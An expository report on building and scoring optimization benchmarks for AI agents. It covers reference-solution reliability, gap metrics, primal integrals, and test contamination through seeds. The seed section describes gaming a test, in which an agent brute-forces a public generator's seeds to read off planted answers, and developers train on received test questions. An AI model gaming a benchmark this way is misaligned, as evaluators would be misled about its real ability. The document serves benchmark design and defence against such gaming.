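Without a bound on the best possible score, a reference solution could be any distance from optimal. The best reported values in *CO-Bench* and the client-approved solutions in *OR-License* can lack such a bound, as can some references in the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), which covers 41 kinds of electrical engineering task. Many of those kinds have an exact formula for the answer. For generated instances, Trashchenkov also checks that no small change to the reference solution improves its score, but acknowledges that this does not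 prove global optimality for every kind of task.

The delivery example shows how such a check can fail. The tour D-A-E-B-C-D is 18 blocks long, and the three possible swaps of consecutive stops give tours of 18, 18 and 20 blocks. A designer who tried only those swaps would accept 18 as the reference. A 20-block tour would then appear to have a gap of 11% instead of 25%, and an agent that found the best tour would beat the reference. Trashchenkov treats an answer that beats the reference as a sign that the reference was not optimal, and caps the answer's score at 1.

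### How a proved reference can be wrong

Solvers calculate with rounded decimals and have to accept tiny violations. By default, Gurobi accepts 0.00001 as a whole number, namely 0. Suppose a formulation prevents a closed depot from shipping goods by requiring

shipments ≤ 1,000,000 × open,

where "open" is 1 or 0. If "open" is 0.00001, ten units can leave a depot that the solver counts as closed, at almost none of the cost of opening it. The reference is then cheaper than any real plan, and even a perfect agent appears to fall short. The expert reviewers of *FrontierOR* therefore checked whether large constants like this one were reasonable.

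An answer labeled "optimal" may also fall slightly short of the best possible one. *FrontierOR* lets Gurobi stop once the best solution found is within 0.01% of the proven bound, so a plan costing $1 million could be up to $100 more expensive than the best plan. Tso and colleagues count any answer within 0.1% of the reference as optimal, a margin wide enough to cover that difference.

Bugs in the solver are harder to rule out. If the solver rounded 4.8 down to 3 in the bakery example, the faulty cut would remove the plan worth 22, and the solver would wrongly conclude that it had proved 18 to be the maximum. Running a second solver with different code gives some protection.

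The benchmark's own code can also be wrong, and the errors can be far larger. For example, a tour might have to visit three points at (0,0), (1,1) and (2,0), and three more at (100,0), (101,1) and (102,0). If the code omits the constraints that rule out separate loops, a solver would correctly prove that the optimum of the faulty formulation is 12 blocks, with one loop around each group, even though the shortest real tour is 206 blocks.

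Running the checker on the solver's solution would expose this mistake, because the checker would find two loops. *FrontierOR* ran this check on every reference and found missing constraints in the Gurobi programs, wrong terms in the objectives, and overly tight tolerances in the checkers. But an AI coding tool had written both the Gurobi program and the checker from the same transcribed formulation, so a transcription mistake could enter both and the two would still agree. Fifteen researchers therefore spent three weeks comparing the tasks with the original papers, and a typical task went through two or three rounds of repair.

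Trashchenkov found a shared error of this kind. One task asks which section of a power network has failed, given the readings of fault indicators and customer complaints. Three agents named the same section, and the grader marked them all wrong, although they were right. The grader's model of the indicators was off by one position. The reference solver used the same function, so it passed every self-check. Trashchenkov recommends treating a unanimous failure as a sign of a possible defect in the test, though another task that all three agents failed turned out to be sound.

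By that rule, the facility location tasks in *ConstraintBench* should be rechecked. In these tasks, a model chooses which depots to open and which customers each should serve. Six models produced 102 feasible plans, but none came closer than 0.80% to the reference. The formulation that Tso and colleagues print lets several depots share one customer's demand, but their sample prompt and their description of the checker both require exactly one depot per customer.

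The difference can matter because two depots that hold 100 units each can serve three customers who need 60 each only by splitting an order. If Gurobi could split orders and the models could not, some references would be cheaper than any answer the checker accepts. But the mismatch may exist only on paper, and Tso and colleagues offer another plausible explanation for the median gap of 9.41%: the models relied on rules of thumb such as opening the cheap depots. Splitting might also rarely save money, since a depot in the sample prompt holds 500 units while its customers need 60 or 70. Solving the tasks again with each customer assigned to a single depot would show whether splitting had lowered the reference costs.

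### Proofs that another program can check

A solver can write its proof to a file, called a proof log or certificate, and a much simpler program can then check each step. For the bakery, the log could be this short:

1. x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 8 (given: flour)
2. 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 8 (given: oven time)
3. x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4.8 (two fifths of line 1 plus one fifth of line 2)
4. x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 (line 3, rounded down)
5. 7x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 22 (2.5 times line 4 plus 1.5 times line 2)

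The checking program only has to multiply, add and round, and it can use exact fractions, so it needs no numerical tolerances. The check doesn't depend on why the solver chose those multipliers. If a solver bug produced x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3, that line wouldn't follow from the earlier ones, and the program would reject the log.

VIPR, a log format for integer programs, works this way. It also has rules for branching, which combine a bound proved under "at most 1 loaf" with another proved under "at least 2 loaves". A version of the solver SCIP that uses exact fractions can write such logs. VeriPB checks proofs for pseudo-Boolean problems, which are integer programs, like the delivery tour, whose variables are all 0 or 1. Both VIPR and VeriPB can also handle a proof that no solution exists, which ends in a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1.

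A long search produces a long log, which takes time to write and check. The log also proves a result only about the formulation, so it would confirm the 12-block answer for the six points above. Someone still has to compare the formulation with the task description given to the agent. *ConstraintBench* and *FrontierOR* both rely on Gurobi's own report that it has proved a solution optimal.

### River-crossing puzzles without a solution

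A designer has to check that a task has an answer before asking for the best one. A well-known dispute about language models began with a test that lacked this check. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on four kinds of puzzle that a program can make larger step by step. For every kind, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, and the paper suggested that the models' reasoning faced fundamental barriers.

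In one of the puzzles, actors and their talent agents have to cross a river by boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat cannot cross empty. It held two people in puzzles with two or three actor-agent pairs and three people in larger ones. Each model attempted each puzzle 25 times, and a simulator checked every move.

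In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen replied the same month that a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. A boat for four or more people can get any number of pairs across, while a smaller boat for k people can get at most 2k − 1 pairs across. The original study had included puzzles beyond this limit and scored every attempt at them as a failure.

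The simulator could not reveal the problem because it checks only the moves a model proposes. It rejects every answer to an impossible puzzle, as it does a wrong answer to a solvable one. An exhaustive search would have shown that the puzzle was impossible. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat is on one of two banks, so there are 2^13 = 8,192 arrangements. An ordinary computer can follow every legal crossing between them in well under a second. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses this kind of search to verify the shortest solutions to the same four kinds of puzzle. Impossible tasks can test whether an agent admits defeat, but only if the designer knows they are impossible.

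Lawsen further argues that the models received zero for correctly recognizing that the puzzles had no solution, but quotes no river-crossing answer in which a model did so. Lawsen also found that the instructions didn't match the grading in another puzzle, Blocks World, which involves restacking blocks. The prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves, which is NP-hard to find, but the simulator accepted any valid sequence. A model could therefore have wasted effort looking for the shortest one.

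In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and stopped asking for the shortest sequence in the Blocks World prompt. They describe the larger river-crossing puzzles as less suitable for testing planning because they need a bigger boat. They also argue that their finding stands because most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. This is a fair reply to the charge that impossible puzzles caused the collapse, but it is weaker support for a fundamental barrier, because a different model soon solved the same puzzle.

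Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, ten times each. It had little trouble with two-person boats, which includes the 11-crossing puzzle, or with four-person boats, even when 100 pairs had to cross. It did worst when four or five pairs had to cross in a three-person boat. Such a boat can get at most five pairs across, so the hardest puzzles were next to the impossible ones. Random networks and logic formulas are also hardest near the point where solutions disappear. In the original test, the number of pairs grew while the boat stayed the same size, which made a shortage of solutions look like an effect of the puzzle's length.

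## Checking an answer and scoring its distance from the optimum

Once a reference value exists, grading an answer takes four steps. Tso and colleagues read the answer, test every constraint, recompute the objective and compare the result with the reference. For the delivery tour, the whole program fits in a few lines:

```
grade(answer, best):
    tour = read_tour(answer)              # unreadable: infeasible
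    broken = []
    if tour names an unknown point:            add this to broken
    if tour does not start and end at D:       add this to broken
    for each stop in A, B, C, E:
        if tour does not visit it exactly once: add this to broken
    if broken is not empty:
        return "infeasible", broken
    length = sum of the distances between consecutive points
    return "feasible", (length - best) / best
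```

The program should check that an answer is valid before scoring it. A tour through a point F that isn't on the map has no length, so a program that added up the distances first would crash. Trashchenkov warns that a single malformed answer can abort a whole evaluation, and therefore treats an empty value, or text in place of a number, as an ordinary failed solution.

A run can also fail because the connection drops or the usage quota runs out. Trashchenkov's program retries those runs, but it never retries a run that completed normally with a bad answer, since that would turn the score into the best of several attempts. Tso and colleagues instead count both connection failures and unreadable answers as infeasible. Claude Opus 4.6 had 13 such errors in 200 tasks, so up to 6.5 percentage points of its shortfall may have come from formatting or the network rather than from planning.

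### One broken constraint or many

Tso and colleagues give no partial credit, so an answer that breaks one constraint counts as infeasible, just like one that breaks them all. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to its 107 planning tasks, in which agents work from business files to a finished decision. Some of these tasks have several stages, with new events between them, and one infeasible stage means no credit for the whole task, even if the earlier plans were good.

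There are good reasons to require that an answer satisfy every constraint before scoring its cost. Nobody can carry out a roster that puts a nurse in two wards at once, so the cost the checker computes for it is meaningless. Partial credit for each satisfied constraint would depend on how the programmer wrote the checker, since "visit every stop once" could count as one constraint or four. It would also reward a van that never leaves the depot, because that van obeys every limit on load, distance and driving time.

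A feasibility check becomes harder to pass as the number of constraints grows, even if a model's accuracy on each constraint stays the same. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of satisfying each constraint, independently of the others. Its answers would be feasible 90% of the time with 10 constraints, 37% with 100, and 5% with 300. Once nearly every answer is infeasible, the test can no longer distinguish between models. This happened in Tso and colleagues' crew assignment tasks, where average feasibility was 0.8%.

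*SCHEDBench* (2026), which poses scheduling problems in ordinary language, ran into the same difficulty and added two graded measures, the number of violations per assignment in the schedule and coverage. Without coverage, a model could keep its violations low by leaving most of the work unassigned. *HeuriGym* (2025), in which models write programs for nine optimization problems, grades the steps toward feasibility. It measures how often the program runs, how often it produces correctly formatted output before the time limit, and how often that output passes the verifier, each within a given number of revisions.

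A sensible compromise is to keep the feasibility gate in the headline score and report the violations separately. Tso and colleagues' checker already produces a readable message for each broken constraint. If a company could break a rule by paying for it, for example with overtime, the objective should include that cost and the rule should not be a hard constraint.

### The gap and its weaknesses

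For a feasible answer to a minimization problem, the optimality gap is

(answer − optimum) / |optimum|,

and for maximization the sign is reversed. This gives the 20-block tour its 25%. The term needs care, because many people also use "optimality gap" for the distance between a solver's incumbent and its bound, as the textbook chapter *Introduction and Concepts* points out.

"Percentage of optimal" is even more ambiguous. Tso and colleagues subtract the gap from 100%, so the 20-block tour scores 75%. For a tour, *HeuriGym* divides the reference length by the answer's length, so the same tour scores 80%. If a tour is three times as long as the best one, the first formula gives −100% and the second gives 33%.

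A constant added to every solution's total distorts the score, whichever formula a designer picks. Suppose the van takes a minute per block and the driver spends 4 minutes at each of the four stops. Every tour then takes 16 minutes longer, so the best takes 32 minutes and the agent's takes 36. The gap falls from 4/16 = 25% to 4/32 = 12.5%, even though the agent's tour is the same and still includes four unnecessary blocks.

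*Differential approximation* (Ausiello and Paschos, 2005) describes a more extreme version, in which two problems have the same possible answers but one counts the items chosen and the other counts the items left out. Suppose an agent must choose among 100 requests for a meeting room, and the accepted bookings cannot overlap. The best choice accepts 10 requests, and the agent accepts 5. If the objective is to accept as many requests as possible, the agent's gap is 50%. If the objective is to reject as few as possible, the gap is only 5.6%, because the agent rejects 95 requests instead of 90.

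The formula also fails when the optimum is zero, as when the objective is total lateness and the best schedule has no late jobs. Wang and colleagues transform such objectives to make them positive before taking a ratio. In two tasks, they add 1 to a financial return so that the ratio compares final asset values. If the expert earned 10% and the agent 5%, the agent would score 1.05/1.10, or 95%, while an agent that earned nothing would score 91%.

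High percentages can also come from chance. A tour picked at random from the 12 possible ones averages 21 blocks, which is 76% of optimal by *HeuriGym*'s formula, so an agent that scores 80% is only slightly better than random choice. Hassin and Khuller (2001) note in *z-Approximations* that if the worst solution's value is at most some multiple of the best's, an algorithm guaranteed to stay within that multiple may still return the worst solution. The worst tour here is 26 blocks, so a guarantee that a tour is at most 62.5% longer than the optimum would not rule out any tour.

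Easy instances cause a related problem because all the scores bunch near the top. Tso and colleagues caution that once an answer is feasible, reaching 90 to 95% of the optimum is often easy. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), where agents tune the settings of machine-learning programs, reports results as percentages of an anchor value. On one image-recognition task, all twelve models scored between 94.0% and 96.0%, while on Room Selector Tuning they ranged from 0% to 138.7%. If the two tasks were simply averaged, Room Selector Tuning would determine almost the whole ranking.

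### Scaling between two points

In *Measuring the Quality of Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming Problems*, Zemel (1981) asked what properties a proper measure of solution quality should have. Gutin, Vainshtein and Yeo summarize them in *Domination Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*: the measure is 0 for an optimal solution, smaller for better solutions, and the same for corresponding solutions of equivalent instances. The percentage gap lacks the last property, as the service times show.

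No formula can fix this if its only inputs are the answer's value and the optimum. Demange and Paschos (1996) proved in *On an approximation measure* that such a ratio cannot treat equivalent problems alike. In the delivery van example, if adding the same time to every tour must not change the score, the score can depend only on the difference, which is 4 minutes. If changing the units must not change the score either, then 4 has to score the same as 240, because 4 minutes is 240 seconds. Such a score can only separate optimal answers from all others.

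Frederic Didier, a developer of Google's free scheduling solver CP-SAT, explained in a reply to Vilumaa (2021) in *Primal Integral CP-SAT* that the solver avoids relative gaps because a constant offset changes them. It tracks log(1 + difference) instead. This measure is unaffected by service times but still depends on the units.

A third number solves the problem. Ausiello and Paschos's survey uses the worst solution:

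(worst − answer) / (worst − optimum).

The 20-block tour scores (26 − 20)/(26 − 16) = 0.6. With service times included, it still scores (42 − 36)/(42 − 32) = 0.6. The meeting-room answer scores 0.5 whether acceptances or rejections are counted. A designer can also set the zero point at the random average, which gives the 20-block tour a score of (21 − 20)/(21 − 16) = 0.2.

| Length in blocks | Gap | Gap with service time | Worst-to-best score | Random-to-best score | Tours no better, of 12 |
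|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 18 | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 11 |
| 20 | 25% | 12.5% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 22 | 37.5% | 18.75% | 0.4 | −0.2 | 6 |
| 24 | 50% | 25% | 0.2 | −0.6 | 4 |
| 26 | 62.5% | 31.25% | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1 |

The last column shows the measure Gutin and colleagues prefer, which ranks an answer among all feasible ones. It needs no scale, but it requires counting the better tours, which nobody can do on a large map.

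Finding the worst solution can be as hard as finding the best, as Ausiello and Paschos point out for the longest and shortest tours. Many scheduling problems have no worst solution, because one can always postpone a job by another day.

The random average is easier to compute for tours because it doesn't require listing them. The ten distances in the example average 4.2 blocks, and a tour has five legs, so the average tour is 5 × 4.2 = 21 blocks. But on a map with hundreds of stops, a random tour is so long that any sensible tour would score close to 1. In a problem with many constraints, a random answer is usually infeasible and has no score to average.

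A rule of thumb sets a more demanding zero point, but its result can be too close to the optimum. If the nearest-stop rule finds the optimal 16-block tour, the formula divides by zero. A baseline only slightly worse than the optimum would still exaggerate small differences between agents.

### A pass mark that moves with the bound

Li and colleagues also use three numbers: the agent's objective O, a reference objective R, and a bound B where a valid one is available. For minimization, g = R − O is the agent's improvement over the reference, and W = R − B is the distance from the reference to the bound. The quality score is

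q = ½ × clip(1 + g/W, 0, 2),

where "clip" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 2 with 2. An answer that matches the reference scores 0.5, one that reaches the bound scores 1, and one that is worse than the reference by W or more scores 0. To pass, a feasible answer needs q above 0.4.

Both g and W are differences, so service times and units cancel out. The trouble is that W measures how much the solver managed to prove, which may have little to do with the task. Working backwards, q exceeds 0.4 when O is below R + 0.2W. Suppose the reference is 100:

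| Bound | W | Pass mark | q for an answer of 102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | below 100.4 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | below 104 | 0.45 |

The same answer gets the lowest possible score in one case and passes in the other. The reference could be optimal in both cases, and the only difference could be that one has a weaker proof. A perfect agent would then score 0.5, because no answer can reach the bound. An average quality of 0.4 on such tasks therefore doesn't mean that agents do 40% as well as possible.

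When the bound and the reference differ by no more than the task's tolerance, dividing by W would be meaningless, so Li and colleagues instead measure the answer's distance from the reference in units of the tolerance. Under this rule, matching the reference scores 1 instead of 0.5, and an answer passes if it is worse than the reference by less than 1.4 times the tolerance. For example, if a minimization task has a reference of 100 and a tolerance of 1%, an answer must be below 101.4 to pass.

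If the switch comes exactly where W equals the tolerance, a bound just below 99 would put the pass mark at about 100.2, and a bound just above 99 would put it at 101.4. A slightly tighter bound would therefore make the test seven times as lenient. Scaling by a fixed tolerance throughout would avoid the jump but bring back the effect of fixed costs. Where no defensible bound exists, the evaluator uses the reference with either a tolerance or a known poor solution.

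### How close is close enough

*FrontierOR* allows a margin of 1%, whereas Tso and colleagues allow 0.1%, but its main measure also requires the agent's program to be at least as fast as Gurobi. *FrontierOR* first applies a looser check on tiny instances, and a program that misses the optimum of one by more than 10% is not run on the large instances.

In the delivery example, thresholds of 0.1%, 1% and 10% all give the same result, because the second-best tour is 12.5% longer than the best. The choice matters only when an instance has many solutions of nearly equal value. On a plan that costs $1 million, 0.1% is $1,000 and 1% is $10,000, and a designer has to ask whether anybody would care about the difference. The reference also has to be accurate enough for the threshold, since 0.1% means little when measured against an incumbent that could itself be 20% above the optimum.

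The speed requirement makes the score depend on how long Gurobi takes. If Gurobi solves an instance in two seconds, a program that finds the same solution in three gets no credit. On a hard instance Gurobi uses its full hour, so almost any program that finishes is fast enough. Four of the twelve models in *FrontierOR* had higher scores on the hard subset than on the full set, even though they found fewer feasible solutions and fewer good ones there. The score is a reasonable measure of whether a program is worth using instead of Gurobi, but a poor measure of task difficulty.

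### Averaging over instances

An infeasible answer has no gap, so *SCHEDBench* averages the gap over feasible answers only. This can penalize a better agent. Suppose one agent finds feasible answers to only the five easiest of ten instances, with an average gap of 2%. Another does equally well on those five and also finds feasible answers to the five hard ones, with an average gap of 20%. The second agent did at least as well on every instance, but its average gap is 11%, compared with 2% for the first. *SCHEDBench* therefore limits its claims about solution quality. It also reports the median gap, which a few very bad schedules cannot distort.

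*HeuriGym* puts both aspects into one number. Yield is the share of instances with a feasible solution. Quality is the average of reference cost divided by the agent's cost on those instances, with each ratio capped at 1. The combined index is their harmonic mean:

2 × quality × yield / (quality + yield).

An agent with a quality of 0.9 and a yield of 0.5 scores 0.64. An agent that solves one instance in ten, each perfectly, scores 0.18, whereas an ordinary average of quality and yield would give it 0.55. In the example with ten instances, the agent that solved all of them scores 0.95 and the other scores 0.66. A simpler method is to score infeasible answers as zero and average over all instances. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) scores invalid candidates this way.

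The cap at 1 is harmless when the reference is a proved optimum, but when the reference is a human expert's solution or an incumbent, the cap hides every case in which the agent did better. An agent whose solution costs 10% less than the expert's on one instance and that scores 0.9 on another averages 0.95 with the cap and about 1.01 without it. Wang and colleagues leave the ratio uncapped, so a score above 1 means that the agent beat the expert. However, one poor reference can then dominate the average. If an expert's plan costs twice as much as necessary, an agent that halves the cost scores 2 and can fail another task completely while still averaging 1 over the two.

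*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) uses a compromise for problems in which testing each candidate takes substantial resources. The score rises linearly between known reference points. Where the best attainable value is unknown, the score continues along an exponential curve, so further improvements still raise it, but by less and less. The scale doesn't depend on the results of the agents being compared, so adding a strong agent to a leaderboard doesn't change the other agents' scores.

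### Credit for finding good answers early

All the scores so far measure only the final answer. A dispatcher who may need a route at any moment also cares how soon a good one appears. In *Measuring the Impact of Primal Heuristics*, Berthold (2012) proposed the primal integral to measure this. The gap at each moment is the difference between the value of the best solution found so far and the optimum, divided by the larger of the two so that it stays between 0 and 1. Before the first solution, the gap counts as 1. The primal integral is the area under the curve of the gap over time, and dividing it by the time limit gives the average gap during the run.

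Suppose an agent has ten minutes. It finds the 20-block tour after one minute and the 16-block tour after four. The gap is 1 for the first minute, (20 − 16)/20 = 0.2 for the next three and 0 for the last six, so the average is 1.6/10 = 0.16. An agent that finds only the 16-block tour, also at minute four, ends with the same answer but averages 0.40.

Berthold used the measure to evaluate the search heuristics inside the solver SCIP. Switching them all off raised the average gap during the run from 7.1% to 10.1%. It lengthened the average time to a proof of optimality by only 7%, so that time alone understates the heuristics' effect.

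Solver rankings can reverse when the scoring measure changes. GAMS's *Expanding the focus introducing the MIPfeas benchmark* (2026) ran solvers for up to ten minutes on each of 233 standard instances, with a penalty of 2 instead of 1 until the solver found a solution. In the October 2026 results, HiGHS proved optimality on 128 instances and Nvidia's cuOpt on only 86. But cuOpt's average primal integral, where lower is better, was 0.067 and HiGHS's was 0.305, so cuOpt was much better at finding good solutions quickly.

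The choice of time limit can decide the winner. An agent that immediately finds an 18-block tour and never improves it accumulates 2/18 of a penalty point per minute. Another that finds nothing for four minutes and then finds the best tour stops at 4 points. With a ten-minute limit, the first agent wins by 1.1 to 4. They are level after 36 minutes, and with an hour's limit the second wins by 4 to 6.7. In *The confined primal integral*, Berthold and Csizmadia (2020) give later moments exponentially less weight, so that nobody can reverse the order by choosing a very long limit.

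For agents, the horizontal axis can be search budget instead of time. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery* computes the area this way, which rewards an agent that finds a good program before using most of its budget. *FrontierOR* evaluates only the final solution and acknowledges that it does not compare performance along the way.

### Pass or fail, or a continuous score

An agent that returns the 18-block tour and one that returns the 26-block tour both fail the delivery task under any threshold below 12.5%, but the worst-to-best scale gives them 0.8 and 0. A continuous score can therefore distinguish two agents with fewer instances, and it can show progress while every agent is still failing. An agent can also use it to guide revisions to its own program. *FrontierOR* reports pass rates but uses a graded score during revision. An infeasible solution scores zero, a solution with a gap above 1% gets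 credit for quality, and one with a gap of 1% or less gets a bonus for speed.

A graded score can still jump when an answer becomes feasible. Li and colleagues store a second number for each run, (1 + 2q)/3 for a feasible answer and 0 for an infeasible one. The worst feasible plan, with q = 0, therefore earns a third of the maximum. Under the main rule, improving that plan until it matches the reference adds only another third. An agent trained on this number would have good reason to find a feasible plan before trying to improve it.

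Pass rates are easy to interpret. "Within 1% of the reference on 60% of instances" describes how often an agent produced a usable plan, whereas an average of 0.6 could come from many mediocre plans or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones. However, a pass rate depends on the chosen threshold. Li and colleagues recalculated their pass rates for a range of thresholds and found that several agents with similar pass rates at 0.4 differed at stricter thresholds, because some had only just passed. Plotting the pass rate against the threshold shows how much the results depend on that choice, while each point remains easy to interpret.

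## What fresh instances protect against, and what they do not

When a model takes a generated test, it can use at least four kinds of knowledge from its training, and a new seed makes only one of them useless.

| What the model has learned | Example | Does a new seed remove the advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| The instance's answer | D-A-B-C-E-D is the best tour of the five-point map | Yes |
| The generator's habits | The best plan in every planted bakery problem uses up all the flour and oven time | No |
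| The standard algorithm | A method that improves a tour by exchanging legs | No |
| The source paper | The article that a task comes from, with its specialized method | No |

Few people would call knowing a standard algorithm cheating, since a delivery company would want its agent to know it. Knowing the patterns in a generator's instances is useless outside the test. Knowing the source paper falls in between, because it is ordinary expertise when the problem is new but closer to an answer key when the task is copied from the paper.

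### The chance of meeting the same instance twice

Suppose a generator can produce M different instances, and the training text contains N of them, each drawn at random. The chance that one of these differs from a given test instance is 1 − 1/M, so the chance that the test instance appears somewhere in the training text is

1 − (1 − 1/M)^N,

which is roughly N/M when N is much smaller than M. Srivastava and colleagues put M above 10^15 for every task in *BeyondBench* and N below 10^12, which gives a chance of less than 1 in 1,000. Their figure for N is generous, since it allows for a trillion training examples that all come from this one generator.

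For a test with n instances, the chance that at least one has leaked is about 1 − e^(−nN/M). With 1,000 instances, this chance is 63%, but the expected number of leaked instances is only one, which barely changes the score.

The figure for M is less certain, because it counts combinations of settings and seeds, and many combinations can produce the same puzzle. One *BeyondBench* task asks for n queens on an n-by-n chessboard, with none attacking another. The boards range from 4 to 12 squares across, and some puzzles add starting constraints. Without those constraints there are only nine different puzzles, one for each board size, whatever the seed. Elsewhere, Srivastava and colleagues give a figure of just over 10^12 for this task and for their logic formulas. If M is 10^12, N/M is 1, and the chance that a given instance has leaked could be as high as 63%.

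Random draws are also a poor model of how test questions reach training text. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that popular and duplicated material turns up far more often than the formula assumes. Their standard evaluation set is generated by public code with the published seed 42, so anyone can rebuild and post it. If someone did, those puzzles could enter training text no matter how many others the generator could have made.

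### How many instances a seed can reach

The length of the seed sets a much lower limit. With a 32-bit seed, a generator can make at most 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, instances for each choice of settings. If each takes one second to solve, 10,000 processor cores can solve them all in about five days. For tours of 20 stops, storing the answers at one byte per stop would take 86 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's disk. Taillard's generator has about half as many possible seeds, because its seed, X, must be below 2^31 − 1.

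Planted instances are even easier to exploit, because nobody has to solve them. An agent could run the public generator with one seed after another until the output matches the numbers in the question, then read off the planted solution. At a million seeds per second, a single core would try all 4.3 billion seeds in 72 minutes.

A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, far too many to try. But the random number generator must be able to use all 128 bits. A longer seed would not help with Taillard's rule, because X can still take only about 2.1 billion values.

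### Keeping the seed secret

A long seed doesn't protect a test if people can guess it. *ConstraintBench* and *BeyondBench* both use 42 as the seed, and Ren and colleagues numbered the seeds of their published instances from 300001 to 300256, so someone preparing a model for the next batch could reasonably guess that it starts at 300257. It is safer to take the seed from the operating system's random number generator and keep it secret until the test is over.

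Ren and colleagues recommend choosing seeds after the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. They argue that instances generated from these seeds cannot have been in that data. This is true only if nobody generated the same instances earlier, which is another reason to choose unpredictable seeds.

With fresh seeds, two laboratories no longer test models on the same questions. Ren and colleagues measured how much this affects scores, using three independent batches of 32 instances at each size. For two models, scores differed between batches by no more than 3 percentage points at most sizes, but by 12 to 16 points near the size where performance collapsed. A difference of 10 points between models tested on different batches could therefore be due to which instances were drawn.

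If the organizer keeps the seed secret, everyone else has to trust that the organizer did not pick convenient instances or change them afterwards. A cryptographic hash removes part of this problem. It is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint. The organizer can use it as follows:

1. Draw a long random seed and put it in a file with the generator's code and settings.
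2. Publish the hash of that file.
3. Run the test.
4. Publish the file, so that anyone can recompute the hash and rebuild every instance.

The hash doesn't hide a short seed, because an outsider who knows the code and settings could hash all 4.3 billion possible files to find the one that matches. It also doesn't stop the organizer from trying a thousand seeds in private and committing to the one that suits a favored model. To prevent this, the organizer can announce that the final seed will combine the secret one with a number that nobody yet knows, such as the result of next week's lottery.

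Publishing the seed afterwards does little harm, because by then the instances usually can't be reused as a fresh test anyway. Many models run only on their developer's computers, so the tester has to send every question there. The developer could store the questions, solve them and train the next model on the results. Withholding the reference values doesn't help, since the developer can run the same solver. A contract can forbid this, but the tester can't check whether the developer complies. Once a developer has received a set of instances, its next model therefore has to be tested on new ones. To compare models fairly, a tester can give them all the same new batch at once, before any developer has had time to train on it.

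### Training on earlier versions of a test

*NPHardEval* tested whether training on old versions of a benchmark helps models on new ones. Its developers made five versions of equal difficulty and fine-tuned three small open models on them, one version after another. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples, in this case questions paired with answers but no working. After each round, the models took two new tests, one as hard as the training questions (levels 1 to 10) and one harder (levels 11 to 20). The scores below are accuracies weighted toward harder levels, before fine-tuning and after four versions.

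| Task | Model | Levels 1 to 10 | Levels 11 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a sorted list | Mistral-7b | 0.149 → 0.987 | 0.029 → 0.705 |
| Counting edits between strings | Mistral-7b | 0.058 → 0.480 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Shortest path | Qwen-14b | 0.018 → 0.360 | 0.135 → 0.089 |
| Coloring, yes or no | Mistral-7b | 0.580 → 0.000 | 0.489 → 0.000 |
| Tour within a given length, yes or no | Mistral-7b | 0.627 → 0.000 | 0.169 → 0.000 |

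On the three easier tasks, practice with old versions greatly improved scores on new questions of the same difficulty, but scores at the harder levels also improved much only on the list search. Testing at larger sizes can therefore expose some narrow learning that a test that only changes the seed would miss.

*NPHardEval* concludes from the zeros that the NP-complete and NP-hard tasks are difficult to game. But a model that guesses at random should get about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right. A fall from 0.580 to exactly zero after a single round looks more like the result of badly formatted answers than a failure to learn to color graphs. The experiment also dates from the winter of 2023–24, and training on answers alone prepares a model poorly for problems that need many steps.

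Srivastava and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment. They generated 66,000 puzzles from seed 123, trained five models on them and tested the models on puzzles from seed 42. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 36.1% to 57.4%, while the untrained Qwen2.5-14B, which is twice as large, scored 41.3%. Training on a fifth of the puzzles produced more than half of the gain. Reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, produced almost the same result, 56.2%.

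For comparison, Srivastava and colleagues report that the same model rose from 52.4% to 97.8% on MATH, a fixed set of mathematics problems, after training on the test questions. New seeds therefore prevented a near-perfect score, but the model still gained 21 points.

On the hard puzzles, the model improved only from 16.4% to 28.6%. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to NP-completeness and describe a ceiling of 40 to 45% even after extensive training. But in their own results, GPT-OSS-20B reached 66.8% on the same puzzles after training, which contradicts the ceiling.

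Comparing scores on published and new instances is a common way to look for memorization, but it cannot detect practice on the whole family of puzzles. *Witness* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning on puzzle games with fixed boards, then tested it on different boards with the same rules. In one game, the average number of levels the model completed on the training boards rose from 1.19 to 6.44 after ten training steps. Across the games tested, the gains carried over to the unseen boards, and the gap between the two kinds of board did not grow with training, so those scores alone would not reveal that the model had practiced.

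Practice can also improve how a model handles the test environment, even when it already knows how to solve the problems. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) tested a model on five families of optimization problems in two forms. With training, the model's score rose from 0.962 to 0.992 on problems written out in full, and from 0.204 to 0.815 when it worked through them as an agent in an interactive environment. The model could already solve nearly all of the written problems before training, so the interactive scores alone could give the false impression that it had learned optimization.

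### New wording for familiar problems

A new seed changes the numbers in a problem but not the problem itself. Pellegrino and Mauro (2025) did the reverse in *When Words Change the Model*. They took ten problems from CSPLib, a public library for constraint programming (stating a problem as variables and rules for a solver), and added Sudoku. They asked GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 to write each problem in a modeling language, giving them one attempt per problem and no feedback.

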